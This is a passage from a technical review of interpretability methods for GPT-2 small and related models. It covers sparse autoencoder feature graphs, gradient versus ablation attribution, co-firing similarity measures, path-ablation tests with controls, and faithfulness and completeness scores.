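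The third case is saturation. When the model is almost certain of the next token, slightly lowering that token's logit barely changes the loss, so even the feature responsible for the prediction gets a tiny score. This affects "Copyright (C" less, because the probability of the closing bracket there is well below 99.9%. The loss that Udell's group used levels off as the model becomes confident, but the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is" doesn't, because it equals the difference between their logits.

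Marks and colleagues compared the estimated and exact effects of switching off individual features and error terms on 30 sentences. The simple estimate was generally accurate, but it was too low for the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved it significantly. Layer normalisation probably accounts for some of the shortfall. It removes the stream's overall length, so if one feature made up nearly the whole vector, deleting that feature would have a large effect even though scaling it slightly would have almost none. Early layers have few active features, so each can make up a large share of the stream.

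The extra accuracy requires more computation, which grows with the number of interpolation points and the number of successive sublayers. For GPT-2 small with 36 sets of features, using ten points for each set would take about 360 forward and backward passes, far fewer than 36,000 ablated runs. Udell's group still used the simple derivative. If GPT-2 behaves like Pythia in this respect, their graphs understate the role of the early layers.

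Even an exact effect holds only for the input it was measured on. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish last names that appears to drive a feature after the MLP. On other inputs, the first might fire without the second. To study connections that don't depend on the input, the paper replaces the MLP with a transcoder, a wider and sparser network trained to imitate the MLP's output. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined transcoders with SAEs in GPT-2 small. Their graph is strictly linear through the MLPs and the part of attention that determines what information moves, so those parts need no gradient approximation. However, the transcoder itself only approximates the MLP.

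### The check on "Copyright (C"

Udell's group tested the gradient method on the prompt from the ablation study, using only the residual-stream SAEs. The top result was a path for words beginning with C that ablation had also found. The two methods could easily have disagreed, because one ranks edges by their effect on the next layer's features and the other by their contribution to the loss.

The group ranks nodes by absolute value, which is why C-words come first even when GPT-2 expects a closing bracket. With ")" as the target, a feature that promotes C-words raises the loss, and it ranks as high as a bracket feature that lowers the loss by the same amount.

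The group claimed only that both methods recover a common structure, and one path on one prompt doesn't support much more than that. They judged the circuits to be poor explanations. A fuller comparison would take little compute on such a short prompt. With about 50 active residual features per layer and position, fewer than 2,000 ablations would measure each feature's exact effect on the loss, which could then be compared with its gradient estimate.

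## Can features be linked over a whole body of text instead of one prompt?

An edge in Udell's graphs holds for the prompt "Copyright (C" and may not hold for other text. Balcells and colleagues wanted links that hold in general, so they gave up interventions and instead measured how features in neighbouring layers fire together. They ran GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Their graph includes all of the roughly 300,000 features in Bloom's SAEs as nodes and has a similarity score for each of the 6 billion possible edges.

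Balcells and colleagues processed the text in batches of 4,096 tokens and kept running totals, such as counts and sums of squares, which are enough to compute the scores at the end. Storing every activation would have meant keeping about 3 trillion numbers.

A harder problem is that most pairs of features almost never fire on the same token. In 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer, and in 10 million tokens, 86% still did. A correlation based on so few tokens may be a coincidence. When the group repeated one of the measures on 100 million tokens, the scores changed by only 0.00019 on average. It concluded that 10 million tokens were enough. But billions of pairs with near-zero scores dominate that average, so it is weak evidence about the few strong links.

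### Four similarity measures

Three of the four measures use only whether a feature is active on a token. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as active when its activation is at least 20% of its own maximum. A fixed cut-off for all features wouldn't work, because their maximum activations differ so much that one feature might always exceed it and another never would.

Suppose an upstream feature (in the earlier layer) is active on 50 tokens, a downstream feature (in the next layer) is active on 40, and the two are active together on 38.

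| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | Of the tokens where either fires, on how many do both? | 38 / (50 + 40 − 38) = 0.73 |
| Sufficiency | When the upstream feature fires, how often does the downstream one? | 38 / 50 = 0.76 |
| Necessity | When the downstream feature fires, how often does the upstream one? | 38 / 40 = 0.95 |

The fourth measure, Pearson correlation, uses the activations themselves. With $u_t$ and $v_t$ for the upstream and downstream activations on token $t$, and $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ for their averages, it is

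$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the two activations have an exact linear relation with a positive slope, and 0 when they have no linear relation. For features that fire rarely, the Pearson correlation of the yes/no values is close to the geometric mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is $\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.95} \approx 0.85$ in this example. So a very high correlation requires the two features to fire on nearly the same tokens, whereas necessity can be high even if the upstream feature also fires on many tokens where the downstream feature doesn't.

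### Features that pass through, appear or vanish

Balcells and colleagues call a feature "passed through" if it has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 or more with at least one feature in the next layer. A feature with no such match in the next layer has disappeared, and one with no such match in the previous layer has newly appeared.

The "panic" chain is the clearest case of a feature passing through layers. Its last listed feature, 5/21017, has a correlation of 0.96 with some feature in layer 6, so the chain probably continues.

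More than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the model may build up features in its early layers for later use and then drop them from the residual stream.

The choice of similarity threshold is one of several reasons to doubt that GPT-2 replaces so much of its content at every layer. The group chose it with a manual binary search. Starting at 0.5, an experimenter looked at random pairs with a similarity near the current value, judged from GPT-3.5's labels whether the two features meant the same thing, and raised or lowered the threshold accordingly. The search ended at about 0.95. But the labels can mislead, as they did for the "panic" features. Feature 3/7661 is labeled "names followed by a country or position" and 4/19195 is labeled "the word 'aur'", but both fire on "aur" and their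 correlation is 0.9976. An experimenter who trusted the labels would reject this pair and raise the threshold, so inaccurate labels tend to make it too strict.

A strict threshold also counts a feature as having disappeared when it splits. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for "evidence" and the next has two, one for court cases and one for science. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) consider an idealised split in which the new features fire on separate inputs with the same strength as the original. Each new feature's similarity to the original is then the square root of its share of the original's summed squared activation. (Their measure doesn't subtract the averages, which makes little difference for rare features.) In an even split, both new features score 0.71. To reach 0.95, a new feature would need about 90% of the total. The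 even split therefore adds one disappeared feature and two new ones to the count, although no information was lost.

The count also lacks a baseline. Two SAEs trained on the same layer often share fewer than half of their features, so a similar turnover between neighbouring layers might occur even if the layer between them did nothing. Comparing two SAEs of the same layer with the same measure and threshold would show how much of the turnover is due to GPT-2.

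### Are the vanished features hiding in the reconstruction error?

GPT-2 might also carry a feature forward unchanged while the next SAE simply fails to represent it. The feature would then be in that SAE's reconstruction error. To check this, Balcells and colleagues took the next layer's stream $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$, and projected the error onto the old feature's decoder direction:

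$$(x - \hat x) \cdot d_i$$

If the error contained the feature, this number should grow with the feature's activation $c_i$ in the earlier layer. They plotted the two over many tokens and found no evidence that it does. They concluded that these features probably no longer exist in later layers, possibly because they split or merged.

This rules out the simplest case, in which the error contains the feature in its original direction. If the layer rotates the feature, projecting the error onto that direction can miss it.

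The check also defines disappearing differently, as having a necessity below 0.4 with every feature of the next layer. This excludes features that split. If "evidence" divides into a legal and a scientific feature, each fires only where the old one did, so the old feature has a necessity near 1 with both. Three equally common features that merged into one would count as disappearing, because each would be active on only about a third of the new feature's tokens. The result therefore doesn't cover all the features that the 0.95 threshold counts as gone.

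### Are the AND and OR gates real?

Necessity and sufficiency resemble logical implication. If necessity is 0.999, the downstream feature almost never fires without the upstream one. Balcells and colleagues searched for downstream features with exactly two upstream neighbours at this level or above and described them as approximate logic gates.

For example, 2/20513, a feature for mentions of Estonia, has a necessity of at least 0.999 with both 1/9238 (places in the Baltic region) and 1/12192 (place names, especially Estonian ones). The group interprets this as an AND. They use sufficiency to identify an OR. For instance, feature 1/17435, which responds to "Life", almost always fires when either 0/303 (organisations with "Life" in their name) or 0/7012 (terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life") does.

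But each of these scores establishes only half of what a gate requires. High necessity with both inputs means that the downstream feature fires only when both of them do, but an AND gate must also fire whenever both do. Suppose the two upstream features fire together on 1,000 tokens and the downstream feature fires on 100 of those and nowhere else. Necessity is 1 for both inputs, yet the downstream feature is off for 90% of the tokens where both inputs fire. Similarly, high sufficiency with both inputs doesn't show that the downstream feature is silent when neither fires, so "Life" could also fire on a thousand other tokens.

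The missing numbers are easy to get for a few candidates, since they only require counting three features at once. But even a perfect truth table wouldn't show that GPT-2 computes the result from those inputs. If 1/12192 is really an Estonia feature, 2/20513 may just continue it, and the Baltic feature also fires because Estonia is in the Baltic region.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested combinations more directly in Pythia-160M. They looked for triples in which a residual-stream feature $s$ and a feature $u$ of the next MLP's output jointly predict a residual-stream feature $t$ after that MLP. Their score is

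$$\frac{E[t \mid s, u] - E[t \mid s] - E[t \mid u] + E[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)}$$

where $E[t \mid s,u]$ is the average activation of $t$ when both $s$ and $u$ are active, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose $t$ averages 0.1 overall, 0.5 when $s$ is active, 0.6 when $u$ is active and 4 when both are. The numerator is 3.0. If $s$ and $u$ were independent and their effects simply added up, it would be zero. This score picks out combinations that matter as combinations, which the two separate necessity scores can't do. Droste and colleagues then ablated $u$ to see whether $t$ changed.

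### Do similar features affect each other?

Balcells and colleagues also tested their links with ablation. They divided the range of each similarity measure into ten bins and sampled 110 feature pairs per bin, 10 from each of the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers. For each pair, they set the upstream feature to zero, kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the stream, and recorded the absolute value of the average change in the downstream feature.

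The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, though the relation was weakest for Jaccard. Balcells and colleagues call the measures "at least weak indicators" of causal effect and advise reading the graph as correlational. Ablating one feature at a time can miss a real cause when a second feature has the same effect.

Some of the weakness may come from the units. The group measured raw changes in activation, although they had already found that maximum activations vary widely. A drop of 2 is large for a feature that peaks at 3 but small for one that peaks at 100. Mixing such features in one bin would blur the relation even if every strong correlation were causal. Droste and colleagues avoid this in Pythia-160M by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the target feature. Of the 262,735 triples they selected using co-firing statistics, 14.5% had an effect of at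 least two standard deviations. That cut-off is demanding, and smaller effects can still be real, but most of the links they found with even a fairly refined statistic had no large causal effect.

### Fitting the direction of an edge

Correlation is symmetric, so the direction of each edge in the graph of Balcells and colleagues comes from the order of the layers. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, instead try to find directed edges between features in the same layer. They take activations only from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, a larger model with 24 layers.

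For each of three reasoning benchmarks, they average the layer-12 activations over each of 300 prompts and train an SAE with 256 features on the results. They keep the 64 features that fire most often and put their activations in a matrix $C$, with one row per prompt. Then they look for a 64 × 64 matrix $W$ such that

$$C \approx C\,W$$

Each column of $W$ holds the weights for predicting one feature from the others. One penalty keeps most weights near zero, and another discourages cycles, such as A influencing B while B influences A. The fitted graphs have 226 to 260 edges.

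To evaluate a graph, Meherab and colleagues ablate a feature and measure the effect on the features it points to. They compare features with many outgoing edges to randomly chosen ones and report an average ratio of 5.65, against 1.03 when both sets are random.

However, this ablation only changes the fitted equation, and GPT-2 Medium never runs with the feature switched off. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a fitted weight of 0.4 to another feature, setting it to zero changes the prediction by 1.2, regardless of what GPT-2 would do. The score mostly compares the fitted weights of well-connected features with those of poorly connected ones. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that random features often have no outgoing edges, so many ratios reach the cap of 10. They call their score a lower bound for this reason, but it would probably fall if the comparison included only random features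 with at least one outgoing edge, as they suggest for future work.

The edges in this graph also can't show one feature causing another within a forward pass, because all 64 features are measured in the same residual stream at the same layer. A feature at layer 12 can influence layer 13, but not another feature's value at layer 12. An edge can reflect a shared cause in an earlier layer or a regularity in the prompts, and the method doesn't distinguish between them.

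### Links by direction

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) built feature graphs from the cosine similarity of decoder directions, mainly for Gemma-2-2B. For each feature after a layer, they found the most similar feature in the residual stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. The three similarities suggest where the feature came from.

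| Best match in the previous residual stream | Best match in attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer carried the feature forward |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity can't explain it |

The cut-offs for "high" and "low" differ from layer to layer. Repeating the match backwards through the model gives a "flow graph".

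Laptev and colleagues checked the matches by removing the matched feature at one token and seeing whether its successor switched off. The closest match worked much better than a random choice from the five closest. We should expect some success for matches in the residual stream even where the layer computes nothing.

They also used the graphs for steering, which means changing feature activations to influence the generated text. Starting from ten features for physics and other scientific topics, they suppressed the related features in several layers while Gemma-2-2B continued a sentence about theoretical physics. This balanced avoiding the topic with staying coherent better than suppressing only the original ten did. When they promoted a topic instead, the multi-layer method made it more prominent but often made the text less coherent. Steering along the graph changes more features than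 the baseline does, so the results are better evidence for intervening in several layers than for the accuracy of any single link.

Balcells and colleagues tried cosine similarity on GPT-2 small but dropped it because early results were "not promising". They published no numbers. They suspected that the organisation of the residual stream might change over several layers, so a feature's direction could change while its meaning stayed the same.

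*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such a change in the same SAEs, between layers 0 and 1. 86.8% of layer-0 features have no counterpart in layer 1 with a cosine of at least 0.3, compared with 16.0% from layer 1 to layer 2. In later transitions, 60–70% of features persist. The "panic" feature in layer 0 has a correlation of 0.97 with its successor in layer 1, so at least some features keep their firing pattern between these layers, even though most directions have no match. From layer 1 onward, more features match by cosine than by Pearson correlation, but the thresholds aren't comparable. A cosine of 0.3 is only about three times the average for random pairs of these features, while a correlation of 0.95 requires near-identical firing.

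Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can write in the same direction but fire on different tokens, or always fire together but write in perpendicular directions. Either similarity can therefore be 1 while the other is 0, even if the SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. They also compare how removing each feature changes the model's output. If the rest of the model is linear, the similarity between these changes is the co-activation score multiplied by the cosine of the two directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. For example, a co-activation of 0.8 and a transformed cosine of 0.5 give a similarity of 0.4. Two features that rarely fire together therefore can't have similar effects across a body of text, however well their directions match. The theorem compares SAEs at the same place in a model, so it doesn't directly cover links between layers. It also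 doesn't show whether one feature causes the other.

Decoder cosine similarity and activation similarity often agree within a layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features and reports a high correlation between the two measures, at least over the range of cosines relevant to its experiments.

A high cosine between features in different layers is a good sign of a causal link, but cosine misses many causal links. In the Pythia-160M experiment, 70.2% of triples showed a strong ablation effect when the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all triples. Droste and colleagues also found that in 88.0% of the triples with a strong effect, both the earlier residual feature and the MLP feature had a cosine below 0.7 with the target. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%.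 In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, which covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, the shares missed at the two thresholds were 53.6% and 18.9%.

These figures come from a preliminary study of one layer transition in each model. Droste and colleagues ablated the MLP feature to measure its effect on the target, so the figures cover changes made by the MLP and exclude features that the residual stream merely carries forward. Matching by direction should work best on the excluded features. A cosine graph of GPT-2 might therefore recover many chains like the "panic" one after layer 1 and still miss most of what the MLPs compute.

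### One dictionary for all layers

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* uses SAEs that are shared across layers, mostly for Pythia models but also for GPT-2 small. Features don't need to be matched between layers, because each one (called a latent in the paper) has the same index and direction in every layer. The researchers expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in the following ones, because the residual stream preserves information.

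Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any single token, a latent was often active at only one. The researchers treated each latent's activations as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. Its variance is 0 on each token but 9 over both. Across the models they tested, including GPT-2 small, the variance within single tokens made up only about 1–10% of a latent's total variance.

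This seems to conflict with the "panic" chain, in which a feature fires on nearly the same tokens at layer after layer. The paper attributes the pattern partly to representation drift, the gradual change in how the stream encodes information. If a concept's direction moves between layers, a different latent may fit it better at the next layer. Competition between latents probably contributes too, since only the 32 strongest can be active for each activation vector. The shared SAE also describes GPT-2 small less accurately than Bloom's separate SAEs do. Replacing the stream with the shared SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.27 for Bloom's SAE at layer 11.

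For some of the Pythia models, the researchers tried to undo the drift with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that translates each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained. So a linear change of coordinates between layers, at least of the kind the tuned lens learns, doesn't fully explain why latents switch off so soon.

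## How are the graphs tested, and what do the tests show?

A graph of linked features is a guess about how the model arrives at a prediction. Researchers test such guesses with further interventions, which can answer four different questions:

- Necessity: does the prediction go away if one removes the path?
- Sufficiency: does the prediction survive if one removes everything except the path?
- Specificity: does removing the path leave unrelated text alone?
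- Control: how much damage does it do to remove some other features instead?

Almost any damage to a model tends to lower the probability of its top prediction, so a drop means little without a control. In *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, Udell tried some version of all four tests on the paths from "Copyright (C". Balcells and colleagues only compared their co-firing links with the effects of single ablations.

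### Removing a path

For each path, Udell picked a new prompt that suited its theme, zeroed the path's feature in every layer it covers, and recorded how the next-token probabilities changed. As a control, he zeroed feature 0 of each of the same layers. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Path | Test prompt | Token | Probability before | Path removed | Control removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
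| Brackets, layers 3–7 | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")" | 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| C-words, layers 3–9 | "According to a new report from C" | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, layers 1–10 | the same | "NET" | 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms, layers 4–10 | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI" | 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

The bracket result is the most convincing. GPT-2's three most likely tokens on the Lisp prompt all contained a closing bracket, and their combined probability fell from 61.9% to about zero. The token "(" gained the most, rising 32.6 percentage points from 1.7%. GPT-2 still predicted a bracket, but an opening one instead of a closing one, which looks more like the loss of one piece of information than general damage. The path also came from a three-token prompt about copyright, so its effect carried over to a quite different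 prompt.

The acronym path also passes, though removing its control had a larger effect than the 1.5-point drop suggests, because near 100% a small change in probability can be a large change in odds. Removing the control cut the odds of "DI" from roughly 1,000 to 1 to about 60 to 1, whereas removing the Lisp control cut the odds of ")" by only about 12%. Removing the acronym path cut the odds of "DI" to about 1 to 4. The replacement tokens also support the path's label. Without the path, GPT-2 favoured "irms", "ares" and "ailing", which turn the F into "Firms", "Fares" and "Failing". Without the control, the tokens that gained probability were still mostly capitals, such as "DF" and "ID".

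The drop in "NET" (for CNET) isn't evidence about the C-word paths, because it also occurred in the controls. It would have been weak evidence anyway, since a probability of 14.9% can't fall by more than 14.9 points. The other likely tokens are more informative.

| Token | Probability before | Path 3–9 | Its control | Path 1–10 | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "iti" (Citi) | 10.4% | −10.4 | −1.9 | −4.9 | −6.2 |
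| "rain" (Crain) | 6.1% | −6.1 | −4.9 | +5.2 | −5.7 |

For the path through layers 3 to 9, "iti" fell much further than under the control. The tokens that gained most were the full stop, the comma and words such as "that", which follow a finished word. Under the control, GPT-2 still extended the C, and the tokens that gained included "red" and "ough". This is decent evidence that the path supports reading "C" as the start of something longer.

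The path through layers 1 to 10 looks mislabeled. Removing it raised "ri", "rain", "att" and "rav", which mostly begin ordinary C-words or names, and lowered "NET", "IO", "TV" and "NA". If the path promoted C-words in general, one would expect the first group to fall. It may instead support abbreviations in capitals, although "iti" also fell, which doesn't fit this reading.

### What would a proper control look like?

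Udell's controls have the right number of features in the right layers, but he didn't match them for activity. So few features are active at a time that seven arbitrary ones would all be inactive on about 98% of tokens. Such a control should therefore usually have no effect, which would make it easy to beat.

That makes it odd that the C-word controls did so much damage. At least one of those features must have been active somewhere in the prompt. It may have been active at the first token, where GPT-2's residual vectors are unusually long and many features may fire. The printed code zeroes a feature at every position, including that one. Udell doesn't report which features were active, so this is a guess.

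*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) has a better design. It ablates sets of features selected for in-context tasks, where a model picks up the task from examples in the prompt. It also ablates 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features fire. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and architecture. Using 20 control sets instead of one also shows how much the damage varies from set to set. Adding this control for one of Udell's paths would take only 20 more runs of the model.

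Even with a better control, removing a whole path tests its features but not the edges between them. Zeroing a bracket feature in each of five layers would block the information whether or not the earlier features sustain the later ones. One way to test the edges would be to zero only the layer-3 feature and check whether the later features' activations fall sharply and the model no longer predicts ")" as a result.

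Strong edges don't guarantee that outcome. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that even when each step in a chain depends on the one before it in this way, the last step need not depend on the first. In his example, borrowed from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one feature in a network may trigger both a second feature and something that cancels that feature's effect.

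### Does the removal disturb unrelated text?

Udell also ran ablations on hundreds of short passages sampled from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and averaged the changes in the logits. The averages looked like random noise. He had hoped for no effect at all and called the result disappointing.

A reader of the post suggested that features are only roughly perpendicular, so removing one will always disturb others a little. But the edit does nothing on passages where all the path's features are inactive, so the noise must come from passages where at least one is active. That feature could be active because it applies to the passage, or weakly active because of interference from other directions. Sorting the passages by the feature's activation would separate these cases, which an average over all of them can't do.

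In a footnote to their later post, Udell's group wrote that the first attempt had been too small and that the results "do clean up at scale", but they gave no figures. Specificity is therefore the least documented of the four tests on these paths.

### Keeping only the path

Udell tested whether the features on a path were sufficient by ablating all the others, and the output logits became meaningless. He concluded that the strongest form of his hypothesis, that the graph by itself is the circuit, must be false.

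The test was very demanding, though. Keeping only one of the roughly 50 features active at layer 6 leaves a vector made of that feature, a constant and the reconstruction error, and the later layers have probably never received anything like it. To predict ")" after "(C", GPT-2 also needs to represent things unrelated to brackets, such as that the text is English, so a path could carry all the information about the bracket and still fail the test.

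*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses a gentler version. Marks and colleagues set the features outside the circuit to their average values at the same position in similar sentences. In "The athlete that the managers like", the model then still receives the usual signals of such a sentence, and the circuit only has to supply whatever distinguishes this one. They define faithfulness as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

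where $m(M)$ is the average metric for the full model, $m(C)$ is the metric when only the circuit $C$ keeps its real values, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the metric when every node is at its average. If these are 3.5, 2.6 and 0.5, faithfulness is 2.1/3.0 = 0.7. A perfect circuit scores 1.

Completeness is the same quantity for everything outside the circuit:

$$F(M \setminus C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

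Here, the researcher replaces the circuit's activations with their averages and leaves the rest unchanged. If the metric falls to 0.8, the score is 0.3/3.0 = 0.1. Despite the name, a low score is good, because it means little of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

Marks and colleagues computed both scores for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, averaged over four types of sentence. Fewer than 100 feature nodes were enough to account for most of the model's performance. When they built circuits from neurons in the same way, they needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Setting a few feature nodes to their average values eliminated the behaviour, while doing the same with neurons took hundreds. *RelP* (2025), which scores nodes by a different attribution method, reports nearly the same faithfulness scores for the same model.

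These are good results, but they have several limits:

- The faithfulness test starts at layer 2. Early features respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from the ones used to find the circuit.
- Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits' error nodes aren't comparable to single neurons. Without the errors in the residual stream, the model was severely disrupted and faithfulness stayed low however many features they kept. Errors in the attention and MLP outputs mattered less.
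- The 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause, which they interpreted in detail, has a faithfulness of only 0.21. The readable graph therefore accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour it depicts.

The comparison with neurons is also in dispute. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a "neuron" is any single coordinate of the vectors under study, whether or not a nonlinear function has acted on it. Many of these coordinates, like those of GPT-2's residual stream, have no special status, so one would expect a circuit made of them to be large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) revisits the same agreement benchmark but separates MLP activations, the units inside the MLP, from the coordinates of the MLP's output. It argues that circuits can be sparse in neurons too. If that holds up, the main advantage of features is that people can interpret them more easily.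 Crowdworkers in the Marks study rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

Udell didn't compute either score for his GPT-2 graphs. Removing the bracket path is close to a completeness test, and the result was good, since almost nothing of ")" was left. The only sufficiency test was the harsh version, which failed.

### Causes that mask each other

Like the gradient scores, ablating one feature at a time can miss a real cause if another feature has the same effect. Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. The bottle would still break if either rock were missing, so removing them one at a time suggests that neither mattered.

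A related case is a backup that acts only when the main cause is missing. Researchers have found such backups in language models, including attention heads that take over when others are switched off. Ablation reveals the main cause, but it reveals the backup only if the researcher first removes the main cause and then searches again.

It is less clear how often the symmetrical case occurs. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component's share can still be measured. He still considers the risk serious because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missing nodes would not be a random sample.

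*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the problem using AND gates, OR gates and "adders", which are nodes to which each input contributes its own share. The paper proves that disrupting parts of a working run recovers all the inputs of AND gates and adders, but not of OR gates. Restoring parts of a disrupted run recovers all the inputs of OR gates and adders, but not of AND gates. Ablation is a test of the first type, so Mueller advises injecting features where they are inactive as well as removing them where they are active.

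The same analysis shows why a graph can be faithful without being complete. Suppose GPT-2 had two bracket features, either of which was enough to predict ")". A graph with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, since that feature produces the prediction by itself. But the graph would be incomplete, because the other feature would still produce the prediction if the graph were removed. A complete graph must include every input to an OR gate, though one is enough for faithfulness. On the Lisp prompt, the prediction of ")" fell to about zero when Udell removed the bracket path, so apparently no backup was strong enough to preserve it.

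### States the model never meets

An intervention can also mislead in the opposite way, by having an effect that reveals nothing about how the model normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how far several common interventions move activations from their natural distribution. All of them moved activations noticeably, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but if it switches on a mechanism that ordinary text never activates, the model can give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

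Zeroing an SAE feature is among the milder interventions. Mueller considers setting a component to zero generally unprincipled, but makes an exception for units that are zero by default, as SAE features are. Zeroing a feature can still produce an unnatural combination of activations. Without intervention, the bracket feature is never off after "(C" while the rest of the stream, including the reconstruction error, reflects an open bracket.

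Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how much this matters by planting such mechanisms in GPT-2 small and three larger models. They added pathways to an MLP and set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value it reached on any of their test prompts, so the pathways never fired in normal use but an intervention could set them off. To see whether a successful intervention depended on these pathways, they switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer flipped.

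In GPT-2, an activation's distance from the nearest natural activation was useless for detecting interventions that worked through a planted pathway. It scored 0.35 to 0.47 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. These interventions produced activations that were, if anything, closer to natural ones than those produced by other interventions.

Liu and Chen had more success by testing the neurons downstream of an intervention. They forced every later neuron back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In the original GPT-2, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But the variants of this test scored just 0.54 to 0.64 on one of GPT-2's two tasks when a planted pathway kept each neuron in its normal range and only the combination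 was abnormal. The interventions also changed answers by replacing or shifting parts of the stream, not by ablating SAE features. The result makes it less likely that Udell's path removals worked through some abnormal route, but nobody has checked them directly.

### Can one trust a single node?

The quality of a path is limited by the quality of its features. Three studies have tested GPT-2's features one at a time or in small sets.

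In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) audited Bloom's layer-8 SAE with 83 concepts, such as astronomy, law and beekeeping. For each concept, he wrote eight prompts that involve it and eight that don't, and used the difference between the average activations on the two sets as the concept's direction. He then looked for the feature with the closest decoder direction. Only seven of the 83 matches had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired on the prompts about its concept.

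One in seven is 14%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from under 1% to over 50%. Bal's toy experiments suggest a possible mechanism. In a small model where he knew the true features, some pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. The SAE learned one feature for the axis, which matched both features in the pair almost perfectly but could fire for only one of them, because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

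This failure can't produce a false node in an ablation graph, because a silent feature has no edges there. It matters more for links based on direction alone. Bal's other measurements are more relevant to Udell's nodes. He compared the effect of ablating a feature on its own concept's tokens with the effect on other concepts' tokens. The median ratio was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34. The interval includes 1, which would mean that a feature affects other concepts as much as its own, so seven features aren't enough to establish that these features are specific at all.

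Four features together were also the nearest match for 22 of the 83 concepts. Feature 8/14149 alone was the nearest for eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether it has several roles or his estimated directions share some component unrelated to the concepts. A node like this is a problem for someone reading a graph because any single label would leave out most of what it responds to.

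Cho and colleagues tested a simpler kind of feature, which fires on a single word and its variants. They removed each feature wherever it was active and compared the change in that word's logit with the change from removing random features of similar strength. For 220 features in one layer of GPT-2, the word's logit fell significantly more than it did when they removed random features. When they read predictions directly from that layer, the word stayed near its original rank in only 26.8% of cases, so the layer's other features mostly didn't make up for the loss.

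Part of this result comes from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. They picked ones whose decoder directions resemble a word's embedding, and GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so subtracting such a direction will tend to lower the word's logit even if no later layer uses the feature. They addressed this with a second control group matched for similarity to embeddings, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests across their models.

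The findings on depth come from larger models, mainly Google's Gemma. In Gemma, ablating a late feature changed the output 13 to 30 times as much as ablating an early one, but ablating an early feature disrupted the intermediate layers 4 to 16 times as much. If GPT-2 works similarly, a weak effect on the output is no reason to discard an early node.

The choice of SAE also mattered. Across all the larger models, removing a feature significantly lowered its word's logit in 178 of 208 layer tests. But with one family of SAEs, trained on Llama models, the word returned to near its old rank 96–98% of the time. Even on the same Gemma model, two kinds of SAE gave different results for the same words. A node's causal importance therefore depends partly on the SAE, and the same concept might rank quite differently in a graph built with OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 than in one built with Bloom's.

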